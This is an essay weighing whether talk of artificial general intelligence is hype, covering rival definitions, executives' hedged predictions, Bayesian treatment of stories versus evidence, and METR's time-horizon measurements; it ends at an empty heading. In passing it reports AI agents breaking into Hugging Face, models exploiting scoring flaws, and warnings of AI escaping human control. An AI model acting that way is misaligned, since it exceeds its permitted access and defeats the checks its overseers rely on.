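# Is Talk of Artificial General Intelligence Inflated by Hype? Stories and Evidence in the Debate over AI's Future

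## What does it mean to call AGI talk hype, and how does a story differ from evidence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program, by contrast, is narrow AI because it is superhuman at chess but can't do other tasks. The phrase goes back to the late 1990s, and the researchers who took it up in the following years used it to name their shared cause at a time when talk of thinking machines could damage a scientist's reputation. Several large companies now name AGI as their goal, but they have no shared definition of it or test for it.

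Some people say AGI is "already here", while others call the term "meaningless". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Well before that, *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) had rejected the whole idea, calling AGI a vague label that refers to no particular imminent technology. Calling Brockman's or Huang's words hype means accusing them of claiming more than the evidence supports, and judging that accusation requires knowing what they claimed.

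### One term, several definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing each step. The definition leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. It also does not exclude physical work, so a strict reading could require the system to do plumbing and nursing.

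OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a different test for AGI, $100 billion in profit. That figure is easy to check, but it depends on market conditions. A narrow product could reach it through a monopoly, and a price war could keep a brilliant system from reaching it. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that the two companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress.

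A third definition comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard model of human cognition, it divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI models on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%, with the worst gaps in long-term memory storage.

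*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most demanding of the working definitions. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This excludes a model that a company keeps in its own laboratory, and one that excels at law and programming but fails at one other desk job.

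Even here the wording is inconsistent. In a footnote, the institute describes its AGI as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than nine in ten accountants, lawyers and other desk workers, but worse than the best of them, could meet the main definition but not the one in the footnote. A system that beat every human expert but cost ten times as much as their labour would meet the footnote's definition but not the main one.

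Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has one of the most permissive definitions of AGI. He argues that it arrived with the first large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The early language models were clumsy, but he considers them general because people could ask them to do almost anything, including things nobody had trained them to do.

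Astra passes that last test easily, as did models from 2023. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester reports that Astra also meets a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Astra fails by the standard of Gary Marcus, a researcher and long-standing critic of the industry. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus as saying that Astra manages one or two. Forrester and Marcus each deserve credit for setting a standard before the model existed, but each also judged whether Astra met it.

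It is harder to say whether Astra meets OpenAI's own charter because, as Tech Trenches points out, the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI's published results include 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These percentages do not compare Astra with professionals, so they cannot settle the question, but they give some reason to doubt that Astra would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's requirement of superiority on nine tasks in ten.

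Two people can agree on every score Astra has earned and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, the association of AGI researchers, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. More measurement may not produce one. Walsh, a researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), suspects that the word "general" permanently rules out any single test.

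Hanna and Bender go further and conclude from this looseness that the term serves mainly to inspire awe and attract money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly came close to agreeing days before the launch. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing one. The objection works well against the bare claim "AGI has arrived", which nobody can check. It is much weaker against the Forecasting Research Institute's version, which events could clearly confirm or refute. A claim that uses a vague word can still be meaningful if the speaker says which sense they intend.

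### Hype, forecast and scenario

From here on, hype means claims about a technology that are stronger than the speaker's evidence supports, whether or not the speaker is sincere. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) follows the philosopher Placani, who describes hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Placani's definition compares a claim with what the machine can do, while the one used here compares it with what the speaker had grounds to say. The difference matters for claims about the future. Someone who announces on the strength of a rumour that AGI will certainly come next year is hyping, even if it then comes. A careful forecaster who gave it a 30% chance was not hyping if nothing happened. Warnings of catastrophe can also be hype under this definition, and flat denials can be judged by the same standard.

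Sincere talk can still be hype, for a reason that LaCroix and colleagues explain well. Many terms in AI have a technical meaning much narrower than their everyday one. "Agent" suggests a being with purposes, but in engineering it can mean a program that repeatedly generates text and calls other software until some condition is met. An audience hears the everyday meaning, and a speaker who is challenged can fall back on the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting" and count "general intelligence" among the terms that allow it. Nobody has to intend the effect, since investors, editors and conference reviewers reward the exciting word anyway. Their analysis shows how a word can oversell a machine, but not by how much, since that depends on what the machine does.

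A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute collected one from a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, put the median year at 2050. The panel's agreement is the resolution criterion, the rule fixed in advance that decides whether the forecast came true, so strictly speaking the experts were predicting what most of them would agree on.

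Readers easily lose such details, and the institute once did too. In an earlier round, it asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each of several descriptions as the best match for the state of AI in 2030, then reported the shares as the probabilities of those outcomes. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute changed its wording. The two quantities can differ widely. If 23% of a panel would choose one description whatever happened, that share would not measure how likely the description was to be accurate.

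A scenario describes in detail one way the future could go, and its author need not claim that it is likely. It can include exact dates without being a forecast. Musser recalls that the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* went into operation on 12 January 1992, and that Skynet, the machine enemy of the early *Terminator* films, reached its "new order of intelligence" on 29 August 1997. The screenwriters were not wrong when these events didn't happen, because they had never said how likely the events were. Readers make a mistake when they give a scenario the confidence that only a forecast could justify.

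### Two questions that people run together

Whether a claim about AGI exceeds the evidence depends on the claim and the world, not on why people believe it. People can believe a well-supported claim for reasons other than the evidence, or misread the evidence and believe a claim that goes beyond it.

Someone may hold a well-supported belief for a bad reason. For example, they may believe that AI systems can break into computer networks because they saw it in a thriller. AI systems can do this, but the thriller would have been just as gripping if they could not. Someone else may hold an exaggerated belief for a respectable reason, such as trusting an expert who is usually right but was wrong this time. Tracing a belief to a film therefore does not refute it, and finding that a belief is true does not show that its holders reasoned well. One can test their reasoning by asking whether they would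 now believe something different if the evidence had come out the other way.

### Measuring the strength of evidence

That check has an exact form. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of making it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of making it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs changes of belief, then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

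Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will exist by 2036 on the Forecasting Research Institute's main definition. Next year, an independent auditor reports that a commercial system has done a paralegal's job for a month without help. The reader thinks such a report has a 40% chance of appearing if AGI will exist by 2036 and a 10% chance if it won't. Because the report is four times as likely in the first case, the reader multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even and raises the estimate to 50%.

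The same result is easier to see by counting. Out of 100 imagined futures, AGI arrives by 2036 in 20. The report appears in 8 of those 20 (40%) and in 8 of the other 80 (10%). A reader who sees the report is in one of these 16 futures, and AGI arrives by 2036 in half of them.

The absence of a report is also evidence. AGI arrives in 12 of the 84 futures without one, so a year without a report should lower the belief that AGI will arrive to about 14%. Seeing something can raise a belief only if not seeing it would have lowered it. Someone who would have taken a report as proof that AGI is coming, and silence as proof that companies are hiding something, is not responding to evidence.

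The ratio depends on the claim being tested. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration, building a model of the surroundings, setting goals, and planning as the abilities it tests. A high score is strong evidence that a system can work out the rules of a new game. It is weaker evidence that the system matches people at most cognitive tasks, because a system well short of that might also score highly. ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress and said that it was not claiming AGI.

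Repetition can also mislead. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16. The first would raise the reader's belief from 20% to 50%, and the second would raise it to 80%. If the second is only a newspaper retelling the first, its ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 50%. LaCroix and colleagues describe a loop in which a phrase passes from research papers to headlines and back into company messages. Someone who sees it at every stage may well feel that the evidence is growing.

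### What a story can add

The same reader, again starting at 20%, might instead read a gripping account of the month in which a laboratory's system overtakes its makers. A good writer could have produced it whether or not AGI is near, because its vividness and detail depend on the writer's skill and patience, which vary little with the true state of the technology. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. Even a ratio of 1.1 would raise it only to about 22%.

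Writers do not need AGI to be close in order to imagine it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces thinking machines in fiction from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* through 1940s stories by Isaac Asimov and Murray Leinster. Čapek wrote before anyone had built an electronic computer. Bender adds that technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on what their audiences already know from such fiction.

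A story can justify a change of mind when it shows readers a way the claim could come true that they hadn't considered. The calculation above assumes a reader who has already thought of every such way, and real readers have not. Suppose the 20% came from two routes to AGI, at 10% each, and the story shows a third, in which companies use AI systems to speed up AI research itself. The reader thinks this over, decides that it adds 5 percentage points, and moves to 25%. That change is reasonable because the reader learned of a new route, and a dry paragraph describing the same route should have the same effect. If the paragraph leaves the reader at 25% and the story leaves the same reader at 60%, the other 35 points came from the way the story was told.

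A story can also count against the outcome it describes. If a capable writer trying to make an outcome believable has to rely on a lucky coincidence at the crucial step, the reader has learned where the difficulty lies and may sensibly lower their estimate of how likely the outcome is. The author's identity can matter too. If an insider has a record of accurate predictions and would have written a different account had the lab's work been going badly, the story is a kind of testimony, and the reader can assign it a likelihood ratio like any other observation.

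However, novelists and executives have many reasons to describe how AGI could arrive, and few to describe how progress could stall because of costs, unreliable products or a shortage of electricity. A reader who adds every new path to the 20% and never looks for missing paths in the 80% will raise their estimate without having learned anything about which future is coming.

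## How do AI company leaders frame their predictions of AGI?

The best-known predictions of AGI come from people who are building it or selling the equipment for it. Hardly any of these predictions has the defined event, date and probability that a forecast needs. Instead, the people making them use recurring ways of speaking that can make a claim sound firmer than it is.

### What the leaders have said

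Altman's tone has varied. In January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Altman, 2025). Two weeks later, amid rumours that the company had already made the breakthrough in secret, he told fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). That summer he called AGI "not a super-useful term". In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) found that other executives were also backing away from the word, and thought the flat reception of GPT-5 in August was a large part of the reason.

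Altman soon returned to the word AGI. In early 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports both remarks and his concession that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. In August he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports this and an estimate from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, that the company was about 80% of the way there.

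Brockman's claims about AGI grew stronger during 2026. In the spring, he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text-trained models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". The trade magazine R&D World quotes him as saying at about the same time, "I'm basically 70 to 80% there". By September, he was saying "we're into the AGI era now" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

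In March 2025, *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quoted Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Goldman's survey of that period includes Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Huang has said twice in 2026 that AGI has been achieved, first on a podcast in March and then in a September post, which TechRadar covered in *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

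All six run or helped found companies that profit from high expectations of AI. Altman's position is unusual because Forbes India's *Sam Altman* reports that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though his other investments make him worth an estimated $3 billion.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Definition used | Deadline | Probability | Financial interest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | "confident we know how to build AGI" | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | None | None | Runs OpenAI; no direct stake | Altman |
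| Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI | His own judgement | End of 2026 | None | As above | Infobae |
| Brockman | Spring 2026 | "70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | "Next couple years" | "Extremely clear", no number | Co-founder and president of OpenAI | R&D World |
| Brockman | September 2026 | "we're into the AGI era now" | "Most people's AGI threshold" | Reached, or the next model | None | As above | Stratechery |
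| Amodei | By March 2025 | AGI "could come as early as 2026" | None quoted | None, only an earliest date | None | Co-founder and head of Anthropic | Barfield |
| Musk | By August 2025 | AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026 | None quoted | None, only an earliest date | None | Founder of xAI | Goldman |
| Hassabis | By August 2025 | The world is "on the cusp" of AGI | None quoted | None | None | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | Goldman |
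| Huang | March 2026 | AGI already achieved | An AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth $1 billion | Reached | Not applicable | Runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips | R&D World |
| Huang | September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | None | Reached | Not applicable | As above | TechRadar |

Nobody in the table gave a numerical probability that AGI will arrive. Altman's August 2026 statement has the firmest deadline, but he also decides whether OpenAI has met it.

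### A word that changes its meaning

Altman did not explain in *Reflections* what the traditional understanding of AGI was. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* gives two possible definitions, the one in OpenAI's charter and the $100 billion profit test in the Microsoft contract. A company could know how to meet one without knowing how to meet the other. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that he does not expect AGI as the contract defines it "anytime soon". Altman may have meant the charter's definition, so the two men may not disagree.

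A month before *Reflections*, Altman had used the word in a much smaller sense. He told a New York Times conference that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". He said the world would go on in mostly the same way, and many of the dangers OpenAI had warned of would come later, during the long progression from AGI to superintelligence. The technology journalist Heath compared this with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". Defining AGI more modestly brings it closer and shifts the great hopes and fears once attached to it onto superintelligence. By August 2026 Altman was emphasizing invention, telling TIME that a model that could invent things came closest to his idea of AGI. He expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to do so in a way that mattered.

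Company leaders may have changed what they mean by AGI in good faith. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now calls AGI "this blurry thing". Machines did turn out to be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, and anyone might revise the concept after learning that. But a listener who hears "AGI" in both 2023 and 2026 will assume that the same prediction is coming true, when the speaker may have replaced it with an easier one.

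### Hedges that no outcome can refute

Amodei's "could come as early as 2026" gives the earliest date he thought possible. Someone could honestly say this whether they put the chance of AGI by then at 2% or 60%. The remark will look prescient if AGI arrives in 2026, but it won't have been false if AGI arrives in 2050. Musk's "as soon as" works the same way. In February 2025, Altman put several hedges into one short sentence, which Barfield quotes: "Systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". He describes the systems as only starting to point to AGI, and "coming into view" implies that they haven't fully arrived.

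Predictions that include a number can also be hedged. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", though it might take longer. The wait sounds short because it is given in days. Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen. Counted from the date of the post, the range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038, and Altman's caveat that it might take longer removes the upper limit.

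A year later, Altman came closer to a real forecast when he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people cannot by 2030. He gave a date, and "very surprised" suggests perhaps a one-in-ten chance or less that the prediction fails. The event is the weak part of the forecast, because in the same interview, according to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was. By his own account, something close to the prediction may already have come true.

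Someone who admits uncertainty in a prediction deserves more trust than someone who doesn't, but the word "could" doesn't show how much uncertainty there is. "A 20% chance by the end of 2026" is just as cautious and far more informative. A single outcome can't refute that prediction either, but with many such predictions, an outsider can check whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

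Brockman's "70 to 80% there" and Chen's 80% describe the company's progress toward AGI, but a reader can easily mistake them for the probability of reaching it. Infobae points out that Chen's figure is an internal estimate and that there is no universal scale for measuring such progress. GPT-5's 57% score in *A Definition of AGI* at least came from published tests in ten domains. Even a sound measure of progress would not give a date for AGI, because the last fifth could contain the hardest problems and take longer than everything before it.

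### What insiders can see

Altman admits in *Reflections* that talk of superintelligence sounds like science fiction, then adds that within a few years "everyone will see what we see". Brockman spoke of having "line of sight to much better models coming this year". Both men ask the public to trust them about something only people inside OpenAI can inspect.

AI company leaders do have an advantage over outsiders, because they see new models before release. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March. During those months, an employee who said that a much better model was coming knew it existed, and an outsider who dismissed the claim as marketing was wrong. A claim based on that kind of knowledge is much more likely to be made when it is true than when it is false.

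The same interview shows the limits of this advantage. OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and Brockman did not expect the public to take to it. He called this his "prediction error". He also said that when engineers wait for AI to take over a task, it always takes "a little bit longer than you expect", although the result then surprises them. His record suggests that insiders are good judges of what the next model can do but no better than others at predicting what will follow from it. That would make "Much better models coming this year" a more reliable claim than "It is going to go to AGI", which is a guess about models that nobody has built.

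Some insider evidence is anecdotal. Brockman told Kantrowitz about a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had worked on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. In Brockman's retelling, the problem was perhaps one "humanity would never solve". He named neither the physicist nor the problem, so listeners could not check how hard it was or whether the solution was correct.

Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies betting on them. If so, those companies would be full of people who expect AGI soon whether or not it was near, and their predictions would not be independent of one another.

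### Inevitability and the race

"It is going to go to AGI" is a flat prediction, and Altman ends his sentence about the few thousand days with "I'm confident we'll get there". When a speaker treats arrival as settled, the questions left are when it will happen and who will get there first. A laboratory that stops building then seems only to let a competitor get there first.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, that partly uses this argument and partly departs from it. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they write that building smarter AI is imperative, and that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They also say that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". Yet they write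 that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. If the laboratories could keep that promise, superintelligence would not be inevitable.

The competition is real, and a company that pauses alone loses ground. But executives' statements about AGI also help drive the competition, because each announcement that the goal is close gives rivals a reason to hurry. The essay proposes shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before developers pass each new threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That commitment is more concrete than most of its leaders' statements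 about AGI, since outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes the figures.

### Promise and danger together

In his post accompanying the essay, Altman warned that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* covers an interview in which he described a future where people lose the power to decide and invent for themselves, and said "I don't want to be a Labrador".

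The day after the post, Altman spoke at the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business. He said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. He also spoke of a "new renaissance". Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Amazon announced a wider partnership at the event, including the sale of OpenAI's latest cybersecurity model through Amazon. The word AGI does not appear in the article.

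The warning and the celebration are consistent. A technology that could transform medicine could well do terrible harm too, and Amodei has for years described both outcomes for what he prefers to call "powerful AI". But both assume that enormously capable systems are coming soon, and neither is evidence that they are. An audience arguing over whether superintelligence will save people or enslave them has stopped asking whether it is coming. A listener who has already taken Altman's promise into account should not raise their estimate of how likely such systems are after hearing his warning, because both come from the same view of where the technology is heading.

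Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave Barfield a harsher interpretation. He imagined a company head saying "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which would leave the public dependent on the people who raised the alarm. Such warnings would affect listeners in the same way if the speaker were sincere, so their effect doesn't show whether commercial motives explain them.

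### Declaring the milestone reached

Huang's statement on the podcast in March 2026 made headlines as a claim that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates an app which goes viral, is worth a billion dollars for a while and then "kind of dies away". Under that definition, his claim is that an AI agent can produce one short-lived hit. That would be remarkable, but it would fall far short of matching people at most cognitive tasks. One success in thousands of attempts would be enough, and it could be due largely to luck.

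Huang himself said, "The odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%." People built Nvidia using abilities such as planning over many years and recovering from mistakes, which the usual definitions of AGI include. By those definitions, his concession is a reason to say that AGI had not arrived in March.

In September, after the release of Astra, he posted that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it. By his March definition, AGI had arrived six months before Astra, and he didn't say whether he now meant something more demanding. TechRadar wrote in a headline that he seemed to be "just trying to sell next-gen Nvidia GPUs", the chips used to train AI. The post gave that reading some support, since it mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and the need to bring 400,000 online.

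Brockman's "AGI era" is even vaguer. He told Stratechery that "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model" that would cross most people's threshold. Brockman could announce an era without claiming that any existing model qualified as AGI, and there is no test for whether an era has begun, whereas someone who calls a particular system AGI can be asked to test it. In quick replies, the AGI Society objected to the lack of a test and Marcus applied his own.

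Altman had gone further in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports him saying that the singularity, which the article describes as the point where AI surpasses humans, had arrived. An expert replied that the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face did not prove it. A month later Altman told TIME that AGI would come by the end of the year, although AGI usually means AI that matches humans, which would come before AI that surpasses them.

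### Those who doubt the timetable

Not everyone inside the industry talks this way. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, a company publicly committed to building general intelligence, when he said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", meaning training large language models with more data and computing power. He was doubting his own employer's main line of work, so his statement is harder to attribute to self-interest than a confident one would have been. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, over three-quarters of respondents agreed that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

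Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, observed that leading models can solve complex mathematics and still fail at "some very dumb problems". Brockman accepts this and says that AGI, when it comes, will "still be jagged". Whether such failures rule out calling a system AGI depends on the definition. A system that fails at some simple tasks could meet a definition that requires success at most tasks, but not one that requires success at all of them.

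The doubters' wording needs the same scrutiny. LeCun gave no date. He ruled out one route to human-level AI, so a company that combined language models with some new method could reach AGI soon without proving him wrong. The scientists' survey likewise concerned a method, not a timetable. Kersting told Barfield that matching human intelligence "will take a long time, if ever". His prediction is easier to refute than "as early as 2026", because an early arrival would prove it wrong, but he did not say how long a long time is. Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society that for a quarter of a century he had heard researchers promise to solve the problem "next year with a little bit more data". That is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it does not show when the problem will be solved. By contrast, the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave both a probability that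 AGI will come and a median year for its arrival.

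## What do the measurements show, and how do they become headlines?

Outsiders can test released AI models, though they cannot inspect what company leaders say they see in their laboratories. These tests are the best public evidence of how fast AI is improving. The most influential come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

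### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to get around an old problem with test scores. Models soon answer nearly every question on a test correctly, and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Measuring tasks by human working time puts easy and hard tests on the same scale.

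METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second and the hardest take many hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as one hour. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

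Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the values of h and b that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with h = 2 hours and b = 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

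A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

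*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series in round figures. The first four models are OpenAI's and the last is Anthropic's.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

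In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 16 hours or more, and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model fails, and it was running out of them.

### How far to trust the trend

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, it grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months.

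The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But because the trend is exponential, even a large error in this figure changes the estimated doubling time much less. The doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.6 months if the true figure was 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. Progress was fast in either case, although nobody can tell from this one result whether it was speeding up.

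Reanalyses have reached a similar conclusion. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR treats as exact. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

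Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human time, may take more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model that improves slightly can therefore cross most of that range at once, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the easy range, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was outside that range.

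Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measure. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its own peers, so we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The criticism of the tasks is sound, and METR's researchers make it too. Their tasks involve no other people or competing agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punish a mistake. However, a bias that affected all the timings equally would shift every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. A bias would produce a false trend only if it changed with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might create such a bias, and has asked METR for the data to check.

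### From a chart to a panic

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and says it is only a slight exaggeration to claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many people had taken the first version as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, which the study did not show. In January 2026, METR published a note by its researcher Thomas Kwa responding to such misinterpretations.

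The note did not prevent more of them. When the result for Opus 4.6 appeared a few weeks later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that it had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked" because the trend seemed to be speeding up. That result had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the point that caused the most alarm was also the least certain one on the chart so far. This happened because a model that can do nearly all the tasks will get both a record score and a very wide interval, and the interval is easy to leave out of a headline.

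The result for Mythos set off another wave in May. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that Mythos still had plenty of room to improve at 80%, and that the chart covers only software. He is right that a 50% success rate is weak evidence of reliability, which matters a great deal to employers. METR answers that horizons at 80% have grown at much the same pace as those at 50%. That is a good answer about growth on METR's tasks, but it may not hold for ordinary work.

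### One model, two scores on the same day

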